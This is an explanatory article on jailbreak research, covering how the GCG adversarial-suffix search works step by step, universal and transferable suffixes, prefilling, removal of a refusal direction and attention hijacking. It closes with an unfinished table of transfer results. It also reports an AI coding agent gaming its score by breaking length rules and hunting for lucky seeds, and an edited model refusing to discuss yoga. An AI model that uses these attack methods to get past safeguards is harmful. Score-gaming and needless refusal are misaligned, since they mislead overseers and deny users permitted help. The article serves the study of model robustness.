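# Jailbreak attacks on language models and how they differ from ordinary robustness tests

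## Background: refusals, adversarial inputs and threat models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or other safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to build a bomb. People search for jailbreaks on purpose, by hand or with software. Language models also fail when nobody is trying to break them. For example, a misspelled word can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. Researchers test for both kinds of failure and tend to call what they measure "robustness" in either case, since both tests change the input and check the effect on the output. This makes it easy to mistake a good score on one for a good score on the other.

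### Tokens and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare one, a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary holds a fixed number of them, V, and each token has a number from 1 to V. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as

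$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first n tokens and $x_{n+1}$ for the next one. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of H tokens is the product of the separate steps:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

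If the first token of a reply has probability 0.9, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the pair has probability 0.45.

A chatbot is a language model with a fixed template around the user's words. The software puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) first, then a marker for the user's turn, then the user's text, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user controls only the typed text, which makes an attack harder. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that earlier attack methods assumed control of the tokens immediately before the reply, which makes an attack much easier than it is in a chat window.

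Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can do things its developers don't want it to do, so they train it further. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual sequence. The model first learns from good answers that people have written. Then people compare candidate replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When people prefer "I can't help with that" as the answer to a dangerous request, training makes the chatbot more likely to refuse.

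A refusal is therefore a matter of probabilities. The training makes refusing words very likely after a dangerous request, but the knowledge needed to answer may still be in the model, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can try to re-enable it. The probabilities also depend on every token in $x_{1:n}$, including those the user chose, so a different wording might make a refusal less likely. No developer can train on every wording, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

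### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial inputs began well before chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on spam filters to 2004 and credit two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to construct adversarial inputs by optimisation.

One group worked mainly on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Write the picture as a list x of m pixel values between 0 and 1, the classifier as f and the wrong label as l. They wanted the change r that solves

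$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \;\; x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Researchers got a well-known image network to label a variety of pictures "ostrich" by making changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person but get different labels from the network.

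The tool for finding such changes is the gradient. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. During training, software works out how the loss would change if each of the model's weights moved a little, and it moves the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks the same question about the input: for each pixel, how much would the loss rise if that pixel got slightly brighter? The answers, one number per pixel, make up the gradient with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

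$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and η the change to the picture. Every pixel's value changes by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Their explanation of why this works needs only a simple model, one that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and each pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by εmn. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.007, it rises by 7. Goodfellow and colleagues used this value of ε on a real image network, and it is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. If each pixel's direction is random instead, the effects mostly cancel. The total change in output averages zero and is typically about εm√n in size, or 0.07, a hundredth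 of the change produced by choosing the directions.

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured a gap of this kind on handwritten digits. Their three small networks misread about 2% of clean test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised that to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of about the same size, found by search, produced errors on 100% of the images. The search continued until it succeeded, so the 100% rate was guaranteed, but the distortion it needed was surprisingly small. Even when random noise made the digits barely readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

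### Why text is harder to attack

Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount the way a pixel can, for example from 0.500 to 0.507. Changing a token means replacing it with another, and because token numbers carry no meaning, token 4,001 may have nothing to do with token 4,000.

An attacker can still compute a gradient by writing each token as a list of V numbers, all zero except for a single 1, and calculating how the loss would change if those numbers shifted slightly. But these small shifts produce mixtures such as "99% of this word and 1% of that one", which nobody can type. Swapping in a real token is a much larger change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), the second of the two 2013 groups, had already encountered this problem. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published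 in 2013, they suggested moving to the permitted neighbour that lines up best with the gradient.

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues compared text and image attacks on language models. The better of two existing text attacks, each allowed to choose up to 30 tokens, got Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, to produce a toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. Image attacks on four models that accept both images and text succeeded every time. The comparison isn't quite even, because they set no tight limit on how much the image could change, though the resulting changes were small.

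An 8% success rate could mean that the chatbot was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the same researchers built test problems on an older model, GPT-2, for which brute force had already found a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of them, which showed that the attacks were weak. The researchers conjectured that stronger attacks would break text-only chatbots too. A month later, Zou and colleagues confirmed this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a string to add after the request. However, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

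A "small" change is also harder to define for text than for images. A tiny change to the pixels leaves a panda looking like a panda, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This matters less for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and doesn't need to hide the change from anyone. The prompt can be three pages long or look like gibberish, as long as it gets the forbidden answer.

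### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party plants text that works against the user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve it for interview. The employer only asked the system to read the CV, but the system may follow the applicant's instruction.

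Both attacks depend on the model receiving everything as one stream of tokens, including the markers around the user's turn. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* concludes that prompt injection will remain a risk that no product can fully remove.

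People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which led the programmer Simon Willison to publish a post on the difference (Willison, 2024). The official vocabulary doesn't help much. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "direct prompt injection" when the main user supplies the hostile instructions and "indirect prompt injection" when a third party does. It is safer to specify who is attacking whom. This also changes the test, because a third party can't type in the user's turn and may need to hide the text, and a successful attack might leak an email instead of producing a forbidden answer.

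### Threat models and access

A threat model describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Biggio and colleagues give an unusually clear example, in which the attacker has a malicious PDF file and wants a detector to classify it as harmless.

The attacker wants her file to get the most harmless-looking score possible, because the defender could catch a file that scores just under the detector's threshold by moving the threshold slightly. In one version of the threat model, she knows the detector completely. In the other, she knows which features it uses and what type of classifier it is, and she trains a copy on 100 files that the real detector has labelled for her. The detector counts keywords in a PDF, and she can only increase these counts, since adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to break the file. Her budget is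 the number of keywords she may add, which ranges from 0 to 50.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded the simplest ones almost every time after 5 to 10 additions, and an attacker with a copy did only slightly worse. A test that stopped at two additions would have made the same detectors look much safer.

For a chatbot, the attacker's goal might be a usable answer to one forbidden question. The attacker might be allowed to type anything a user can, or only to change some tokens after the request. The budget might limit attempts, money or computing time. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG's usual settings take 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. They assume attackers have a great deal of computing power, arguing that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors was never truly secure. That is a sensible way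 to judge a defence, but it is of little use for predicting how many people will bother to break a given chatbot, which depends on how much money, time and computing the attack takes.

What the attacker can see of the model gets the most attention, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the weights, can watch the model's internal states and can compute gradients. A student who downloads an open model and runs it on a rented machine has this access. GCG needs it.
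- **Black-box with output scores.** The attacker sends text and gets back the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Picture a programmer using a paid interface that returns them. She changes one word and sees the probability that the reply opens with "Sorry" drop from 0.99 to 0.95. The chatbot still refuses, but she knows the change helped, and she keeps it.
- **Black-box with text only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else, like anyone typing into a chatbot's website. He makes the same change, gets the same refusal, and can't tell that he was getting warmer.

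More access to a model gives an attacker more methods, but not always better results. Nasr and colleagues report that human experts working by trial and error routinely outdo the automated attacks. Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it, because an attacker can build an input on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

### Two testers of one chatbot

Suppose someone runs a small perturbation benchmark on a chatbot, using 1,000 exam questions with known answers. Before she has seen the chatbot answer anything, she runs a program once to swap two neighbouring letters in one word out of twenty, chosen at random. The chatbot gets 820 of the original questions right and 790 of the misspelled ones, so she reports a drop of three percentage points. She can give the same misspelled questions to any other chatbot and compare the results.

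The second tester has one request, which the chatbot refuses. He reads each refusal, guesses which phrase triggered it, and rewords the request until the chatbot answers in full on the 400th attempt. He reports that he broke the chatbot, and the 399 failures don't count against that result. If the developer then trains the chatbot to refuse that prompt, the first tester can rerun her 1,000 questions unchanged, but the second has to start rewording again.

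## Gradient-based suffix attacks

A program with access to a model's weights can calculate which tokens to change in a refused request, whereas someone rewording the request by hand has to guess which phrase triggered the refusal. Zou and colleagues published the best-known program of this kind, GCG, in July 2023. GCG appends about 20 tokens to the unchanged request and replaces them one at a time until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The result, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish. Most of GCG's parts came from research done several years earlier on models that had not been trained to refuse requests.

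### From flipped letters to prompts

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. To find the most damaging change, they could have tried every character at every position and measured the loss each time. They estimated the effects from the gradient instead. In the list of zeros and a single 1 that stands for the character at position i, replacing a with b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If the gradient stayed constant along the way, the loss J would change by

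$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for character b. One run of the model forwards and one backwards gives all of these numbers at once, so every possible swap gets an estimate for the price of two passes.

When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, this attack got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. Changing characters at random was far less effective. Training the classifier on randomly altered stories only reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 96%, while training it on stories altered using the gradient reduced the rate to 69%.

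Replacing whole words was harder, because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that were likely to keep the meaning. They could fool a review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Someone writing a jailbreak suffix doesn't have to preserve meaning.

HotFlip needed a new search for every input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one short string that would work on any input, and found it by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. In a task where a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. They also got GPT-2 to produce racist text in response to ordinary input, using 30 racist statements they had written as the target. GPT-2 had no safety training to get around,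 but the method for finding the string would have been the same if it had.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what language models already knew, rather than to attack them. With the prompts it produced, one model sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt written by hand. At each step, the program took one position in the prompt and used the gradient to estimate which k tokens were most promising there. It then ran the model with each of them and kept the one with the best measured result.

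By June 2023, Carlini and colleagues had tried two text attacks on Vicuna. The better one, which came from this line of work, succeeded at most 8% of the time. GCG changed the objective of the search and the swaps it considers at each step.

### The target

An attacker wants a full answer to a forbidden request, but that goal is hard to turn into a loss. The model would have to write its reply before anyone could score it, and the gradient would have to pass back through every token. Aiming for one exact answer, such as a particular set of bomb-making instructions, avoids this problem. However, the attacker would accept many other answers, and the model may be much more likely to give one of those. An exact answer also ties the suffix to a single request.

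Zou and colleagues aimed only for the opening of the reply. If the request is "Tell me how to build a bomb", the target is "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything before the reply, including the request, the suffix and the template's markers, and $x^{\star}$ is the target of H tokens. A target with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Because the target is known in advance, a single run of the model gives the probabilities of all H tokens.

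People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to keep complying. Carlini and colleagues found the same with toxic text, which models continued on their own after the first few harmful tokens.

Repeating the request in the target also matters. If the target were just "Sure", the search could find a suffix that means "never mind, tell me a joke", which would make "Sure" a likely first word but get the attacker only a joke. Even the longer target covers only the opening of the response, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

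### One step of the search

With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Running the model on all of them would find the best swap, but doing so hundreds of times would take far too long. GCG narrows them down in four stages:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at every suffix position. This gives 32,000 numbers per position, one for each token that could go there.
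2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradients, since these should lower the loss the most. Every swap at a position removes the same old token, so the new token's gradient is enough to rank them. With k = 256, this leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Make B = 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
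4. Run the model on all 512 copies, calculate each loss exactly and keep the copy with the lowest.

The program then repeats the process from that copy, normally for 500 steps. It moves to the best of the 512 copies even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps.

A small example shows why the exact measurements matter. Suppose the suffix has two tokens, the vocabulary has five words (apple, brick, cloud, drum and eagle), and the current suffix is "apple brick" with a loss of 4.0. The target opening then has a probability of about 1.8%. There are eight possible swaps, and all the losses here are invented:

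| Suffix after the swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss | On the shortlist (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| brick brick | 4.3 | 4.1 | no |
| cloud brick | 2.0 | 4.4 | yes |
| drum brick | 3.1 | 3.5 | yes |
| eagle brick | 4.5 | 4.2 | no |
| apple apple | 3.8 | 3.9 | no |
| apple cloud | 2.6 | 3.7 | yes |
| apple drum | 4.6 | 2.3 | no |
| apple eagle | 2.9 | 2.8 | yes |

Suppose B = 3 and the random draws produce "cloud brick", "drum brick" and "apple eagle". The gradient predicts a loss of 2.0 for "cloud brick", by far the lowest of the three. Its true loss is 4.4, higher than at the start of the search, because swapping a whole word is too large a change for the gradient to predict well. The program measures the true loss of all three and keeps "apple eagle", which raises the probability of the target to about 6%.

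AutoPrompt would have chosen a position before testing any swaps. If it had chosen the first word, its best available result would have been "drum brick", with a loss of 3.5. Neither method tests the best swap, "apple drum", because the gradient wrongly predicts that it would raise the loss.

### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues gave the program 25 harmful requests, each with its own target opening, and had it search for a single suffix that worked on all of them. The program started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far. This worked better than starting with all 25.

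At each step, the program limits the length of each current request's gradient so that no single request dominates the choice of swaps. It then adds up the gradients to make the shortlists, and picks the candidate with the lowest total loss across the requests. Every candidate must be run on every current request, so a step with all 25 requests takes 12,800 runs instead of 512.

### Results in 2023 and the cost of a suffix

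Zou and colleagues compiled a benchmark called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the harder test, the model had to output a given string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the attack tokens made up the whole prompt. The researchers tested four methods on Vicuna and on Llama-2, a chatbot from Meta, in versions with about seven billion weights. These are the success rates in percent:

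| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | Separate suffix per request, Llama-2 | One suffix on 100 new requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 56 | 84 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PEZ and GBDA are older methods that search over continuous mixtures of tokens but must end with real tokens. AutoPrompt ran with the same settings as GCG, so the difference between its 25% success rate and GCG's 88% comes from letting each step choose among all 20 positions. The choice of method mattered less when the target was easy. With a separate suffix for each harmful request to Vicuna, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% and GCG on 99%.

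Oddly, a single suffix optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of new requests to Llama-2, compared with 56% for suffixes that GCG tailored to each request. This may be because a tailored suffix can make a particular opening to the response likely without weakening the model's tendency to refuse, while a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't depend on the details of any one of them.

The time GCG takes to run its 256,000 evaluations per suffix depends on the size of the model and the length of the text. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack research, estimates that running a model forwards takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with seven billion weights and 100 tokens of text, the whole search needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take an hour on a processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second. An hour is manageable for one suffix,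 but a researcher who wants a separate suffix for each of several hundred requests on a dozen models would have to run thousands of these searches.

Calculating the gradient is a small part of GCG's computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient from the forward pass instead of running a backward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so at the usual settings this removes less than 1% of the arithmetic. Larger reductions have to come from testing fewer candidates or making more progress in each step.

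### What later versions changed

Some later versions of GCG changed the objective or the starting point. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the difficulty lies in the first token of the target. GCG's loss gives that token no extra weight, so the loss can fall because later tokens become more likely while the first remains unlikely. The paper's method first looks for a suffix that makes "Sure" a likely first word for any request. It then starts from that suffix and searches with the full target, so that the reply also addresses the request. With the same total of 500 steps, the success rate on new requests to Llama-2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0%.

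*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) moves further from the original objective by optimising suffixes against the model's internal representations of safety. It uses a continuous search to reduce computation.

Others questioned whether the tokens belong at the end. Carlini and colleagues had found some evidence that they do. On a chat model without safety training, the better text attack succeeded 61% of the time with the tokens after the question and 2% with them before it, though on Vicuna the rates were 8% and 6%. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five chatbots with the tokens at the start of the prompt and at the end, and found that neither position was better overall. Putting them at the start worked better on a Qwen model (60% against 45%) and worse on a Mistral model (71% against 94%).

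In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried every insertion point in 50 harmful prompts, using five attack tokens and 100 steps at each. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. This counts less against suffixes than it may seem to, because a 15-token prompt has 16 insertion points. If all were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss in only about three of the 50 prompts.

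The method puts a probe token in every gap and measures how strongly attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, connects each probe to the markers just before the reply. It then divides the attack tokens among the gaps whose probes have the strongest connections. The measurement takes a fifth of a second, and success rates were 14% higher on average than with the usual placement.

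The largest improvement on Llama-2 among these studies came from searching more broadly. GCG continues from one suffix at each step and discards the rest, so a poor early choice can waste the remaining steps. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the total at 500 steps but make ten separate runs of 30 steps, then give the four most promising suffixes 50 more steps each.

They also changed how the program picks suffixes. Some loss remains even after a suffix works on a request, so a search that minimises the average loss can keep lowering it on easy requests without succeeding on the hard ones. Their program also uses the loss on the hardest requests and the number of requests with a low loss. With optimisation on 20 requests, this raised GCG's success rate on 200 test requests to Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%. Using the new criteria only to pick the four suffixes gave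 55.0%, and using them only to pick the final suffix gave 65.2%.

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the successors. For ordinary GCG on the same Llama-2 chatbot, Zou and colleagues reported 84% with a single suffix, Xiao and colleagues 43.7%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40% and Liu and colleagues 19.5%. The studies used different requests and judges, and Eddoubi and colleagues optimised a new suffix for each request. A 20-point improvement over GCG within one study is therefore smaller than the spread in GCG's own success rate across studies.

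*Claudini* compares methods more fairly by giving 33 of them the same amount of computing and having each one force five models to output random sequences of ten tokens. GCG came eighth with an average loss of 4.43, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt, about 11 for PEZ and GBDA, and 3.23 for the best successor. Automatically tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss to 3.26, almost matching that successor at its standard settings. Tuning also helped some successors, the best of which reached 2.51. The test removes features designed specifically for jailbreaks and includes no request to insert tokens into, so it is unfair to methods that depend on either. But as a test of search alone, it suggests that tuning GCG could have achieved a good part of the published progress since 2023.

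### Algorithms written by AI agents

The main result of *Claudini* (March 2026) came from having AI agents write new attack algorithms. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, the code and scores of the existing methods and a fixed computing budget. For 100 rounds or more, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm to search for suffixes, ran it and checked its score.

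One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks whether messages to another model are safe. The suffix had to make it skip its reasoning and pass a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 19 of the 40, while the best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 30 and 32. An attacker who got past the filter would still need the model behind it to answer.

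The other test was a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers used algorithms that the agents had developed on smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to force the model to output random tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% even after automatic tuning. The random tokens had no meaning to exploit, so the agents must have found better general search methods.

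The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings. Their few original ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again, and they didn't find a fundamentally new kind of attack. Access to the earlier work was a large part of their success. With only GCG and an internet connection, Claude's best loss in development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. In one run, Claude also began to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved the score during development but didn't help on the held-out queries.

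### How far to trust a failed search

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour a great deal and in ways that are hard to predict, so the gradient provides little useful information. They also say that existing automated attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. However, their own gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases against one defence, a protective prompt that its developers had also found with gradients, compared with 98% for their attack based on reinforcement learning.

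These results are compatible with those in *Claudini*. A gradient attack can work extremely well after enough tuning and still fail at its standard settings, so a failure, like Carlini and colleagues' 8% on Vicuna, doesn't establish that the model is robust. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, for example, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-OSS-20B on only 4.0% of AdvBench requests, but they used 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of GCG's usual number of evaluations.

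A developer who has the model's weights can test it more thoroughly by running a more extensive search for suffixes and trying other kinds of attack. *Claudini* recommends attacks developed by AI agents as the minimum test for any new defence. Someone without the weights has to optimise a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers to the target.

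## Why optimised suffixes work and when they transfer

A GCG suffix means nothing to a human reader, but adding it to a request can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have explained this by looking at the first words of the reply, the model's internal activity and which parts of the prompt the model draws on. These explanations fit together fairly well. They are also relevant to transfer, because a suffix made on one model can only work on another if both models fail in a similar way.

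### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models that had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, an open model from Google, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that such an apology is rarely followed by instructions. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers by making a few opening words likely. The chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to these requests.

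To see whether the training had changed anything further into a reply, the researchers took harmful answers and compared the chat model's next-token probabilities, p, with the base model's, q, at each position. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through bomb-making instructions. Reinforcement learning scores the chatbot's own replies, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations to penalise.

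Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, but the rest of the answer still has probability 0.8 given that token. The whole answer now has probability 0.0008, which looks safe, but anyone who can get the first token in place still has an 80% chance of getting the rest.

Someone running an open model can write the start of its reply, a technique called prefilling. The chat version of Llama-2 produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% with 40 tokens. GCG works towards a similar opening indirectly, by optimising a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is".

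Training Llama-2 to recover from a harmful opening weakened GCG but didn't stop it, so suffixes probably do more than supply such an opening. Qi and colleagues gave the model further training with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. Prefilling then succeeded in at most 4.5% of cases. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests, where suffixes still worked about four times as often as a ready-made opening. Part of the improvement may come from ordinary refusal training, because about half of the time the new training used a plain refusal with no harmful opening.

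Shallow training still occurs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations just after the request for 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the averages:

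$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this at every layer and kept the direction that affected refusals most cleanly. To remove it from the model, they took away the part of each activation x that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is r scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ pointed along the first, (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

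The researchers tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction made the models far more likely to comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

They then found a working suffix for a small Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful requests. Just before the reply, activations for such requests normally point strongly along the refusal direction. A random string of the same length barely changed this, but the adversarial suffix made the activations look much like those for harmless requests.

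As the paper acknowledges, that result came from one suffix on one model, and some of its other results suggest that refusal isn't always so simple. After the weights of Llama-2 70B were edited to remove the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ, but steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak might therefore suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent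 the request as harmful.

### Attention drawn away from the request

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight normally draw on the request, but with the suffix present they drew much more on the suffix.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied this effect using 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised on a single request, for a Gemma model with about two billion weights. Across 741 requests, most suffixes worked on more than 2%, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

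The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the last few template tokens, which open the assistant's turn, from attending to the suffix. Almost all the jailbreaks then failed. Cutting the suffix's links to other parts of the text had this effect only occasionally. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

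To measure how much the suffix contributes, they calculated its share of what attention adds at the last token before the reply:

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}}, \mathbf{y} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the total that attention adds in one layer, and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including jailbreak instructions written by people, and the request's share shrank. Suffixes with a larger share tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55).

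A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, but an intervention supports a causal role. The researchers reduced the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their original strength. On prompts where GCG had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9% for Gemma, 16% for a Qwen model and 24% for a Llama model. Scores on tests of ordinary ability dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points.

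The suffixes also helped the attack when the researchers had already supplied an agreeable opening to the reply. This fits the cases where attacks still succeeded in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Plausibly, the suffix draws attention away from the request just before the reply begins, which weakens the refusal direction there. The model would then open by agreeing, and shallow training would do little to stop it from continuing. None of these experiments followed the whole sequence in one model or explained why particular strings of tokens attract so much attention. The attention studies used models of at most eight billion weights.

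### The 2023 transfer results

To attack models whose weights they couldn't see, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once by adding up the losses. They made two suffixes on Vicuna, in two sizes, and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tried them on 388 new requests, with these success rates in percent:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
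|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
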